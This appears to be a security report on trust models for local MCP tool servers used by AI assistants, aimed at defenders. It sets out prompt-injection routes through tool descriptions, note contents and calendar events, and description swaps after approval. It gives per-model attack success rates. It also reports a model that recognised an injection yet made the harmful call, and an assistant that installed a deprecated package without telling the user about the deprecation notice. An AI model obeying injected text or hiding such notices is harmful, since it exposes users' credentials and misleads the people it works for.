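# Security trust models for locally run tool servers used by AI assistants

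## How an AI assistant starts and uses a local tool server

A local tool server is a small program that gives an AI assistant abilities that its language model lacks. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, query a database or call an online service. The assistant application, which is the program the user talks to, such as a chat app or a code editor, can do these things itself or pass the work to tool servers. A local tool server runs on the same computer as the application, under the same user account.

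Almost all tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how AI assistants find and call outside tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now oversees it through its Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation describes MCP's original setting as a single AI application communicating with a server process on the same computer. Its use has since spread to finance, law and business software, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

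Anyone can write a server. The MCP project publishes a few reference servers, including one for reading and writing files, and companies publish servers for their own products. Many others come from individual developers, who upload them to public catalogues as they would any other package. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six of these catalogues. Some of the servers on offer are out of date, and the NSA repeats a warning from the MCP project that many popular ones are no longer actively maintained.

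Fewer figures are available for servers in actual use. The most useful for 2026 come from Pluto Security, which records the MCP servers on its customers' machines. In its data up to August 2026, the median organisation had 288 distinct servers and the median machine had three, including remote servers, which run on somebody else's computer. Among machines with at least one MCP server, 57% ran a local process. The number of distinct servers grew by 72% to 98% between May and August in the four customer environments that Pluto tracked. Companies that pay for this kind of monitoring may well run more servers than others, so the counts could be higher than is typical across the economy, but the choice of customers probably doesn't explain such fast growth.

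Much of this use is still informal. In July 2026, the software company Stacklok surveyed 100 senior engineers at American and British enterprises, Forkast reported. While 41% said they had MCP in production, 86% of the use was experimentation or local development.

### The notes-search server

The running example in this report is a laptop owner who keeps several years of notes in a folder and installs a server so that an assistant can search them. The server has three tools. `search_notes` finds notes that contain given words, `read_note` returns the text of one note, and `sync_notes` downloads new notes into the folder from a cloud notes service at api.notes.example. To download notes, the server holds one API key, a secret string that identifies the owner to the service. The server is started with a package runner, a command such as `npx` or `uvx` that fetches a published package and runs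 it in one step.

The same laptop holds three things the notes server doesn't need: an SSH key (a file that lets the owner log in to other machines), a saved login for a cloud hosting account, and a browser profile with the cookies that keep the owner signed in to websites.

### From the configuration entry to the answer

Suppose the owner wants to ask, "What did we agree with the landlord about the boiler?" Before the assistant can look, the application's configuration file needs an entry for the server:

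```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/notes-search", "/Users/sam/Notes"],
      "env": { "NOTES_API_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

`command` and `args` together make up the launch command, which the application runs to start the server. The `-y` makes `npx` install the package without asking first. The path sets which folder the server searches, and `env` sets an environment variable, a named value that the new process can read, which here holds the API key. The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local servers uses this layout for Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat app. Other applications vary it slightly. Microsoft's code editor VS Code also reads entries from a file inside a project folder, so a developer can receive an entry along with a colleague's code.

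Claude Desktop runs the launch command whenever the user opens the app, which may be hours before anyone uses the server. VS Code first asks in a dialog whether the user trusts the server, though Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* warns that the dialog does not appear if the user starts the server directly from the configuration file. On the first run, `npx` has to download the package, and Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, to expect a "failed to connect" status until the download finishes. The server then runs as a child process, meaning one started by another process, and normally under the same user account as its parent.

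The application and the server communicate over stdio, a connection defined in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026). The application writes messages to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, two text streams that every command-line program has. Each message takes up one line and follows JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for numbered requests and replies. The server may write logs to a third stream, standard error, which the application may keep or ignore. The connection needs no network port. The server keeps running between calls, and if it crashes, the application should restart it. When the application quits, it should close the server's input stream, wait for the server to exit, and kill it if it does not.

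In older versions of MCP, the application and server open with a handshake in which they agree on a protocol version and tell each other which features they support. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake, according to the Model Context Protocol project's list of changes. Every request now carries the version and the application's capabilities in a field named `_meta`, so the server can handle each one independently. An application can first send a `server/discover` request to learn what a server supports, but it does not have to. Applications that work with both old and new servers should send it anyway as a probe. A server from before the revision will return an unfamiliar error or nothing, and the application then falls back to the handshake. Many servers will keep using the older versions for some time, so administrators should expect to see both kinds of exchange in message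 logs.

Next the application sends `tools/list`, and the notes server replies with its three tool definitions. One of them might read:

```json
{
  "name": "search_notes",
  "description": "Find notes that contain the given words.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The server's author writes the tool definitions, and nothing in the protocol checks the descriptions against the code. A definition may also include annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires applications to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server may add a tool or rewrite a description while it runs, and it can notify applications that have subscribed to such changes.

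The application merges these definitions with those from every other connected server and with its own built-in tools. As Li and Gao describe it, each request to the model then contains the application's standing instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. Some applications send less than this. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, Claude Code by default gives the model only the tool names at first, and the model searches for a full definition when it needs one.

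The model reads the question about the boiler and the definitions, then produces structured text that names `search_notes` and supplies the search words. This text is a tool call, and nothing has run yet. The application receives it and normally shows the owner an approval prompt with the tool's name and inputs. The MCP project says that there "should" always be a person able to refuse a call, and in its specification "should" means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. Li and Gao found that Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop ask before each call by default but also offer an automatic mode. Microsoft's Visual Studio editor lets the user approve a tool for the current session, the current project or all future calls. A search tool that runs dozens of times a day is an obvious candidate for permanent approval.

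Once the owner agrees, the application sends the call to the server. On the connection it occupies a single line, but it is easier to read spread out:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_notes",
    "arguments": { "query": "landlord boiler" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
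    }
  }
}
```

The server's code searches the folder and returns a result, usually text. The application adds that text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which might now call `read_note` on the most promising hit before it writes an answer. If a search fails, the error message goes to the model as well, so that it can correct its inputs and try again. A server can also reply that it needs something more before it can finish, for instance a user name, and the application then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. (Servers can use the same route to request text from the model itself, a feature named sampling that the project deprecated in July 2026 but will keep working for at least twelve months.)

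The MCP documents call the assistant application the host. Inside the host, a separate component called a client handles the connection to each server, so a host connected to the notes server and a calendar server contains two clients. Because clients are part of the host, security advice about "clients" usually concerns the assistant application.

### Local and remote servers

The same messages can also travel over the internet to a remote server, in which case the configuration entry holds a web address instead of a launch command. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Sentry, an error-monitoring service whose MCP server runs on Sentry's own platform and not on the user's laptop. The operator of a remote server receives the inputs of each call, can act with whatever account access the user granted at sign-in, and can change the code at any time without touching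 the user's machine. With a local server, the user has a copy of the code, which runs with the full permissions of the user's account on the laptop. People easily confuse the two because the documents call both "MCP servers". In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) relay the complaint that this creates dangerous misconceptions about what a server can reach. A local server may also use the internet, as the notes server does when it sends requests from the laptop to api.notes.example. In Pluto's data, 43% of the machines with any MCP server had both local and remote servers connected.

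### What the process can do, and what its text can make a model do

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. An application can follow this principle in the messages it sends, for example by sending the notes server only "landlord boiler" from the chat. But the notes server is also an ordinary program, and the operating system decides which files it may open based on the user account, regardless of MCP's principles.

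The server process can act without the model. It runs with user privileges, so it can read, change or connect to anything the operating system lets the logged-in user's programs access. As soon as the launch command runs, code in the notes package could read the SSH key, copy the cloud login and the browser profile, and send them all to an address its author chose. The folder path in the configuration entry would not prevent this, since it is only an input that the server's code may respect or ignore. The code could also access the configuration file and any API keys it holds for other servers. The approval prompt would not appear, because it covers tool calls from the model, and none of this requires one. Microsoft warns in its VS Code documentation: "Local MCP servers can run arbitrary code on your machine."

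This matters even if the server's author is not malicious, because someone else may take over the process. Pluto found two flaws in mcp-atlassian, a server with more than four million downloads that connects assistants to the office products Jira and Confluence. In its HTTP mode, where it listens on a network port instead of using stdio, the server accepted connections from other machines without authentication. One flaw let an attacker choose where the server sent its requests, and the other let an attacker write files anywhere the process could. Together they let an attacker on the same network run code on the victim's computer without tricking a model.

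The server's text is a separate risk. Tool definitions, results and error messages all go into the conversation that the model reads, and the model may also have tools far more powerful than a notes search. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this with text from an untrusted source that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs among the places where attackers can plant such text.

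In the notes example, the text could come from the server's author or from the writer of a web page. The author could put an instruction in the description of `search_notes`, which the model may read before anyone has approved a call. Or the author could be honest, but the owner could have pasted a web page into a note without noticing a line in it addressed to AI assistants. When `read_note` returns that note, the line reaches the model. Vetting the author does not prevent this second case, which is why Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* cautions that trusting a publisher does not make every tool result safe. The second case is also the common one, since by Pluto's count 82% of MCP installations are of servers that take in text written by someone else as part of their normal work.

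The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that also used a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the assistant to take message data from the WhatsApp server and expose it without the user's approval. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use, so a user who read the description carefully when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

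Li and Gao tested how well the applications prevent this kind of attack. They connected their own servers to the four applications and compared the tool calls that the models produced with those that the applications carried out, repeating each experiment five times. The applications did not independently check the models' calls, and would even carry out a call to a tool that no longer existed and appeared only in the chat history. A misleading description could therefore steer the model into reading credential files even though the server contained no malicious code. Li and Gao present this as proof that the attack is feasible, not as a success rate. The models they used (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are now old, and newer ones may resist more often. They found only 18 servers with suspicious descriptions in the public catalogues, compared with 833 with exploitable flaws in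 their code. That suggests few authors plant instructions so far, although a scan of published descriptions would miss a server that changes its description later, as the one in the WhatsApp demonstration did.

How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on what else is connected. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) points out on its blog that the risk belongs to the session and not to any one server, because users combine tools from several servers. If a chat app has no tools besides the notes server, an instruction hidden in a note can do little more than make the model run odd searches or give a wrong answer. In a code editor whose assistant can run shell commands, the same note could lead the model to print the SSH key and send it somewhere.

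The two powers call for different defences. A sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system or a container enforces on what a process can read, write or connect to, could confine the notes server to its folder and to api.notes.example. The server's code could then no longer open the SSH key. But text in a note could still lead the model to open the key with the editor's shell tool, which runs outside the sandbox. An approval prompt lets the owner refuse that shell command, if the owner reads the prompt, but it doesn't let the owner refuse what the notes server does on its own after launch. If a sandbox cuts the server off from the network, the server's author can still write a search result that instructs the model to email the notes instead.

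## How the trust compares with a browser extension and a downloaded program

Anyone deciding whether to trust the notes server probably already has rules for browser extensions and for programs downloaded from a maker's website. Both sets of rules help up to a point. The notes server has the same power on the laptop as a downloaded program, but it usually skips the checks that macOS and Windows make when a user first opens one. It can also influence a model that has other tools, which browser extensions and downloaded programs normally don't do.

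The table compares a Chrome extension, a downloaded program and a tool server that an assistant application starts with a package runner, as in the notes example. Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that checks software from outside Apple's App Store before it first opens. SmartScreen is Microsoft's service for judging the reputation of downloaded files.

| | Browser extension | Downloaded program | Local tool server |
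|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The browser's sandbox | Usually none; runs with user privileges | None unless the owner adds a sandbox; runs with user privileges |
| Declared permissions | The author lists them and Chrome enforces the list | Usually none, apart from requests for administrator rights | The author lists the tools, but not the files or addresses the code uses |
| Review before publication | Google reviews extensions for its Web Store | Apple scans for known malware; Windows requires no review outside Microsoft's store | No required review |
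| System checks at first run | Chrome shows the permissions at installation | Gatekeeper or SmartScreen | Usually neither, though antivirus scans still apply |
| Updates | Automatic; Chrome asks again if an update needs more serious permissions | The maker's updater or the owner installs them | A later launch may fetch new code without asking |
| Removal | The owner removes it in the browser, and Google can disable it remotely | The owner uninstalls it, and Apple can block it remotely | The owner deletes the configuration entry, but files may remain |
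| Who directs its actions | Its code and the user | Its code and the user | Its code, and a model that chooses the tool calls |

### A browser extension and its helper program

If the notes search were a Chrome extension, Chrome would run its code inside the browser's sandbox, where it could not open the SSH key or list the files in the notes folder. The author would have to list the permissions it needs, such as access to particular websites, in a manifest file, and Chrome would block anything else. An extension can still do harm with the permissions it has. If it may read every page the owner visits, it can read the owner's webmail, but not the cloud login saved on the disk.

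To search files on the laptop, the extension would need an ordinary program to read them. Chrome lets extensions communicate with such programs through native messaging. According to Google's *Native messaging*, the program's installer saves a registration file with the program's name, its location and the identifiers of the extensions that may use it. The list can't contain wildcards, so the program's author can't allow every extension at once. The extension must separately declare the `nativeMessaging` permission. When it connects, Chrome starts the program in a separate process, passes it the calling extension's identifier, and exchanges JSON messages with it over standard input and standard output.

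A stdio server works in nearly the same way, and Google's registration file even has a `type` field whose only possible value is `stdio`. The helper program is also as powerful as a local tool server. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, explains in text/plain's *Web-to-App Communication* (2020) that the program runs outside the browser's sandbox with the full privileges of the user's account. It can read and write the user's files and make network connections. A tool server therefore has more in common with the helper than with the extension itself, which the browser confines.

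Chrome has more safeguards for helper programs than MCP has for servers. The extension's author must declare the permission and the program's author must list the extension before the two can connect, while MCP requires only one configuration entry. Some extension authors go further and make the permission optional, as with Summarize, an extension that can use a companion program on the user's computer. According to Summarize's *Chrome enterprise*, a new personal installation cannot use the companion, and Chrome asks for the permission only after the user turns on a feature that needs it. The notes server, by contrast, has all its access from the first launch.

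### What Apple and Microsoft check in a downloaded program

Apple sandboxes the apps in its App Store. Programs from elsewhere usually run with the user's privileges, and Apple and Microsoft focus on controlling which of them may start. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* describes how Gatekeeper verifies that such a program comes from an identified developer, that Apple has notarized it and that nobody has altered it since. Gatekeeper also asks the user for approval before opening the program for the first time. The user can override these checks unless an organisation that manages the Mac forbids it.

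To notarize a program, the developer sends it to Apple, which scans it for known malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. Apple can later revoke the ticket, and Macs check for revocations often, according to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*. A ticket is little evidence that a program does only what its maker promises, and the scan sometimes misses malware. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, records that Apple notarized a malicious program known as Shlayer.

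SmartScreen instead relies on reputation, which Microsoft says depends on who signed a file and whether other people have downloaded that exact file without trouble. A new program can trigger a warning even if its maker signed it, and building enough reputation to avoid one can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations. An unsigned program loses its reputation whenever it changes. The user can click "Run anyway" unless company policy prevents it.

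Public MCP servers have no equivalent of either system. An author could publish an attestation, a signed statement about the server that an application checks before connecting, but *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports that public servers have none because no standard exists. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, points out that MCP also has no built-in way for applications to verify that a server is the same one the user approved. The notes entry names a package but no version, so the code that runs next month may differ from the code the owner tried today. An update to a Chrome extension can also change its behaviour overnight, but the new code stays within the permissions the user accepted, whereas new server code can access everything the user's account can.

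How to remove a server depends on how its owner set it up. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) separates servers that a package runner fetches without a permanent installation from those installed with tools such as `npm install` or Docker, which leave more to delete. In both cases, deleting the configuration entry only stops the application from launching the server and does not undo anything the process did while it ran.

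### Why a package runner avoids the first-run checks

Gatekeeper and SmartScreen will not normally show a prompt for the notes server, because both depend on how a file reached the computer and how it is started.

On a Mac, the application that downloads a file can attach a label to it called the quarantine flag. According to MITRE, this system is opt-in, and the steps Gatekeeper takes when a flagged application first runs include a prompt, a signature check and a notarization check. Browsers such as Safari set the flag, but most other software does not, because ordinary apps on macOS 26 leave the files they create unflagged by default (The Eclectic Light Company, *Who decides to quarantine files?*, 2025). The command-line tool `curl` doesn't flag its downloads either, and malware authors often use it for that reason. `npx` and `uvx` are also command-line tools that write their own downloads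 to disk, so the notes package should arrive without a flag.

Windows has a similar label, the Mark of the Web. text/plain (2016) explains that each program that downloads files has to add the mark itself, and that neither the copy of `curl` in Windows 11 nor a script that makes its own web requests adds it. The same is true of a package runner.

Even a server that the owner downloaded in a browser as a marked `.exe` file would start without a SmartScreen prompt once its path was in the configuration file. The SmartScreen check is part of ShellExecute, the Windows function that runs when somebody double-clicks a program. An assistant application needs to attach its own streams to the server's standard input and output, which ShellExecute cannot do, so it uses CreateProcess or something built on it. According to text/plain's *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023), which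 Lawrence last updated in September 2026, programs started through CreateProcess trigger neither SmartScreen nor the older Windows security prompt.

The operating system still provides some protection. macOS scans software for known malware the first time it opens, however it reached the computer, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026), though the newest version may skip the scan if the signature and notarization are in order. An earlier test in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) traced the launch of a small command-line tool and found a signature check, an online notarization lookup and a malware scan, all within about 0.3 seconds. On Windows, Microsoft's antivirus scans files and monitors how processes behave, whichever function started them.

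These scans work best on compiled programs that somebody has already reported. The notes package is probably JavaScript, which is text that another program, Node, reads and runs. The program that the operating system starts is therefore Node, which has already passed its own checks. A newly written script that copies an SSH key would match no known malware. Windows 11 also has a stricter optional feature, Smart App Control, which blocks unsigned programs without a good reputation even if they did not come from the internet. Lawrence says that it also evaluates scripts loaded by script engines, but it is less clear whether that covers JavaScript run by Node, so it can't be relied on here.

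Packages with compiled parts can behave differently. In *Cursor-cli installation method zsh vs bash*, a post on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user reported that installing Cursor's command-line tool on a Mac set off security prompts for two compiled modules and a search program. The prompts appeared with both Homebrew and a script fetched with `curl`, and stopped when the user ran the script in a different shell. This is only one unexplained report, but it is a reason to test. After a first launch on a spare machine, an administrator can run `xattr` on the downloaded files on a Mac, or `dir /r` on Windows, to see whether they carry the label that marks them as downloaded.

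### A local server as "simply a local binary"

In its summary of how it handles security reports, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." (The SDKs are the official libraries for building MCP applications and servers.) If a stdio server crashes the application that started it, or the application crashes the server, the project treats the report as an ordinary bug. Anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing that limit, but the project accepts reports of flaws in its code that let a server escape from a sandbox.

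This statement describes the process correctly, but it covers only the two programs at either end of the connection, not what a server's text might lead a model to do with somebody else's tools.

Den Delimarsky, an engineer who was helping to draft MCP's authorization rules, made a similar argument for ordinary users in den.dev's *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*, published in 2025. Delimarsky suggested replacing "local MCP server" with "local binary" and "remote MCP server" with "remote API" to make the familiar risks visible again. An unknown program on the user's computer "doesn't need prompt injection to exfiltrate data", Delimarsky wrote, because it can simply take the data. The resulting advice is to treat a local server like any other software, by installing it from a reputable source, checking signatures where they exist, and running unknown servers in a sandbox or virtual machine.

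The comparison with a downloaded program is a better starting point than the comparison with a browser extension, and it is right about isolation. But it overstates the checks. Delimarsky expected users to see a SmartScreen warning and click through it, whereas a user who starts the notes server with `npx` will probably see no warning. The comparison also leaves out the model's role. A downloaded notes program would search when its owner clicked a button, but the notes server searches when a model decides to, and the model then acts on the results.

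### LayerX and the calendar event

Both comparisons came up in a dispute in February 2026 over Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that users install in Anthropic's chat app with one click. Each is a single archive file containing the server's code and a manifest of its functions. On 9 February the browser security company LayerX pointed out in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that the extensions look like Chrome's but run without a sandbox, so they can read any file the user can read, run commands and use stored credentials.

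LayerX then showed how an outsider could exploit this. In its demonstration, a user had connected Claude to Google Calendar and to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands on the computer. A calendar event contained instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude passed the instructions to Desktop Commander, which carried them out. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users.

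Anthropic declined to change the design, telling LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic argued that users choose which servers to run and what permissions to grant them. A spokesperson told the magazine that the attack only works on someone who has "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who reported the flaw, replied that AI tools need deep access to be useful, yet their makers "don't see themselves responsible" when that access leads to harm. Paz called for a shared responsibility model that makes clear who is responsible for each layer.

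The two accounts are compatible on the facts. LayerX says no confirmation prompt appeared, and Anthropic says this is because the user had turned prompts off. The "10 out of 10" was LayerX's own rating, and "zero-click" is an overstatement, since the user had to type a request. LayerX's phrase "full system privileges" also goes too far if it suggests administrator rights. Anthropic says the servers have the user's own permissions, which are still enough to do serious damage.

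They disagree about whether the owner, by telling Claude Desktop to stop asking before Desktop Commander ran a command, also consented to commands written by anyone who could put an event in the calendar. Anthropic's comparison with third-party software does not settle this. A user who installs a terminal program accepts that it runs commands, but an ordinary terminal does not take its commands from meeting invitations.

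The missing sandbox also matters less than LayerX's comparison with Chrome makes it seem. Sandboxing the calendar connection would have changed nothing, since it only returned the text of an event. Sandboxing Desktop Commander could have limited which files the downloaded code reached, but the extension is meant to run commands. A prompt before each command would have given the user a chance to stop the attack. The web page pasted into a note would work the same way if the notes owner also connected Desktop Commander.

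### OX Security and the launch command

The second dispute began on 15 April 2026, when the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which criticized the official MCP libraries. To start a stdio server, a developer passes the library a command with its arguments, and the library runs it without checking that it starts an MCP server. Cantina, another security company, quotes the relevant part of the Python version, which describes the `command` field only as the executable to run.

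According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX found the problem in GPT Researcher, which has a feature for adding custom stdio servers, and then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. OX says the affected software has more than 150 million downloads and estimates that there are up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, including more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. It ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a trial malicious entry into nine of the eleven MCP catalogues it tried. OX asked Anthropic to restrict the libraries to commands declared in a manifest or to a list of permitted commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for sanitising any input that reaches it. OX maintains that the problem is "not a traditional coding error" but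 a design decision that every developer inherits.

The headline figures mix two kinds of harm. In one, the user chooses a command that turns out to be malicious. If the notes owner copies a configuration entry from a dishonest author's website, the library runs the command the owner gave it. The MCP project concedes this in its statement, and the risk is the same as with any bad download.

In the other case, somebody else writes the command, and most of OX's evidence is of this kind. Of the ten products in its list of serious flaws, seven let an attacker enter a command through the product's own interface or settings, and at least four of those did not require the attacker to log in. Many of these are services with a web interface, so the attacker gains control of another person's or company's machine. In the remaining three, the attacker got around a list of permitted commands, tampered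 with a connection, or planted text for a model to read. When OX published, the makers of three of the ten products had released fixes.

In a comment on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, a reader who develops an agent product argued that the restrictions OX wanted would not have helped. An attacker who controls both the command and the server it starts can put the malicious code in the server, where no filter on the command will find it. That objection is right when the user chose the server. A list of permitted commands that includes `npx` permits every published package, because the package name is only an argument. In Upsonic, a product on OX's own list, attackers could get around the permitted commands through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`.

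The objection is weaker where outsiders write the command, because a web service doesn't need to accept arbitrary commands from its visitors. OX advises developers to let users pick only from complete commands that the developer has set up in advance, and a library that worked this way by default would probably have prevented several of the flaws on the list. Anthropic is right that the developers of those products should have checked their input, but many didn't, and a safer default in the official libraries for four languages would have reached all of them at once.

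A laptop owner has reason to find out what can write to the configuration file. Malware running under the owner's account could add an entry, but it can already run code, so it would gain little beyond a way to restart later. If an assistant can edit files but has to ask before running commands, however, a hidden instruction that gets it to edit the configuration file turns permission to write text into permission to run a program. The safeguard is the application's consent dialog for new servers, if it has one. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but says that only in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, could an attack succeed without any action by the user.

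### Measuring influence over a model's other tools

A browser extension or a downloaded program normally displays its text to a person, whereas a tool server's text goes to a model that may have other tools. Li and Gao showed in tests that a server could exploit this, but they did not report a rate.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) measured how often tool poisoning works. Between 22 and 24 July 2026, they connected 18 models to two local servers at a time. One was legitimate and offered tools for handling files and sending web requests. The other was malicious, with instructions hidden mostly in its tool definitions. These typically told the model to read a planted secret and send it to an address the researchers controlled. Each run began with a harmless user request. The researchers wrote 45 versions of the attack and ran them through eleven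 popular frameworks (libraries for building AI agents) and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

The experiment covered 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a result. The attack was counted as a success in 22.9% of those runs. In 255 runs, about 2.8% of those with a result, the researchers' address received the secret. In another 487 it received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371 successes the model made a harmful call, but nothing reached the address. Most of those calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call in this experiment. A real attacker would have written tools that passed the data on, so the 2.8% probably understates the danger. The 22.9% overstates it because it includes some runs in which the model only read the planted file.

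The choice of model mattered far more than anything else. These are the rates for some of the 18 models:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply between generations, while Mistral's got worse. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, as finding that more capable models were often easier to exploit. The new figures do not support that as a general rule, nor do they support relying on a newer model that no one has tested. Noticing the attack is not enough either, since in four of its ten failures Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

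The low rates could also mislead. Shaikh and Montaruli took their attacks from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones, and a new wording might work better. An attacker can also choose the most effective version. Across all the models, instructions in a foreign language that presented the theft as a compliance requirement worked 66.0% of the time, while instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked. Even at a 0.4% success rate, a package installed on 10,000 laptops would succeed about 40 times if every assistant had suitable tools. The runs were automated, though, so nobody could refuse a suspicious call, as the notes owner could if the approval prompt was still on.

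Delimarsky's argument implies that an unsandboxed server from a malicious author hardly needs this attack to steal files. Influence over the model matters most for reaching what the server's process cannot, such as accounts that the assistant uses through remote servers and whose logins may never be on the laptop. The experiment is weaker evidence about an honest server that returns a note with instructions in it, since 26 of the 45 versions put their instructions in a tool's description.

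The frameworks did little to stop the attacks. In nine of the twelve setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found no framework that inspected tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, but only because it does not load two tools with the same name, and some of the attacks reused a legitimate tool's name. The researchers built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions, which caught 20 of the 45 versions and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

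Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of the MCP library answered that the protection against a server that changes its descriptions is "host-side review of tool calls", which makes the assistant application responsible. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded of the frameworks, said that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. These replies resemble Anthropic's in the two disputes, and each is reasonable for its own component, but together they leave the decision to whoever connects the servers. For the notes owner, deciding whether to install a notes search therefore includes considering the choice of model and the other tools connected in the same session.

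## Checking a server before its first run

Once the launch command runs, the server's code can use everything the user's account can, so any check on the package has to come first. The table lists six checks in the order the notes owner would make them. Most take only a few minutes.

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Who proposed the package name? | An abandoned server whose name a model picked up in training |
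| Who publishes the package, and do they still maintain it? | An impostor using a company's name, or flaws that nobody will fix |
| What does the launch command do? | A second command tucked into the configuration entry |
| Which version does it run? | A later release that the owner has never looked at |
| What do the configuration files already contain? | A server that malware added, or a second tool with the same name |
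| What happens if the server changes after approval? | New tools or descriptions that inherit the old approval |

### Who proposed the package name

People often ask a coding assistant to set up a server for some service, and the assistant supplies the package name and writes the configuration entry. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that researchers at Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow, read transcripts of real coding sessions in which an assistant had installed or suggested a deprecated server, meaning one that its maintainers had abandoned or replaced. In 98% of those sessions the name apparently came from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. The pattern appeared in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and three Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI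 and xAI.

The 98% describes where the bad names came from. It doesn't measure how often assistants choose one, because every session in the sample involved a deprecated server. Download counts give a better idea of the scale. The deprecated packages that Glow counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, and five of them are among the 100 most downloaded MCP packages on npm, the public registry from which `npx` fetches code. One user can account for many downloads, so the number of people affected is far smaller.

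Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) offers a likely explanation. A ten-year-old tool has thousands of blog posts, forum answers and tutorials written about it, while its replacement may have six months' worth, so a model trained on that text tends to pick the older tool. MCP is only two years old, but people similarly had more time to write about its early servers than about the ones that replaced them. In one of Glow's examples, the user wanted a GitHub server, and the assistant installed an old Anthropic reference server instead of the one GitHub maintains.

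An abandoned server is a risk because nobody will fix its flaws. Glow found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers, though it had not seen anyone exploit them. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an assistant control a web browser. Injected text can lead the assistant to start any program in place of the browser, under the permission the developer gave for web browsing. The maintainers replied that the server had been in an archived, unmaintained repository since May 2025, and said they would look at marking the npm package as deprecated. Deprecation would produce a warning, but `npx` would still install the package. The maintainers can't remove it either, because npm allows a package to be withdrawn only when no other public package depends on it, it has just one owner, and people downloaded it less than 300 times over the previous week. The old GitHub server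 had 185,239 downloads in one week.

Telling the assistant to look up a package before installing it is not a reliable check. Help Net Security reports that in one session the assistant checked npm, received a deprecation notice, and installed the package anyway without mentioning the notice to the user. An organisation can do better with hooks, which many coding assistants support. A hook runs the organisation's own script before the assistant executes a command, and that script could refuse any deprecated package.

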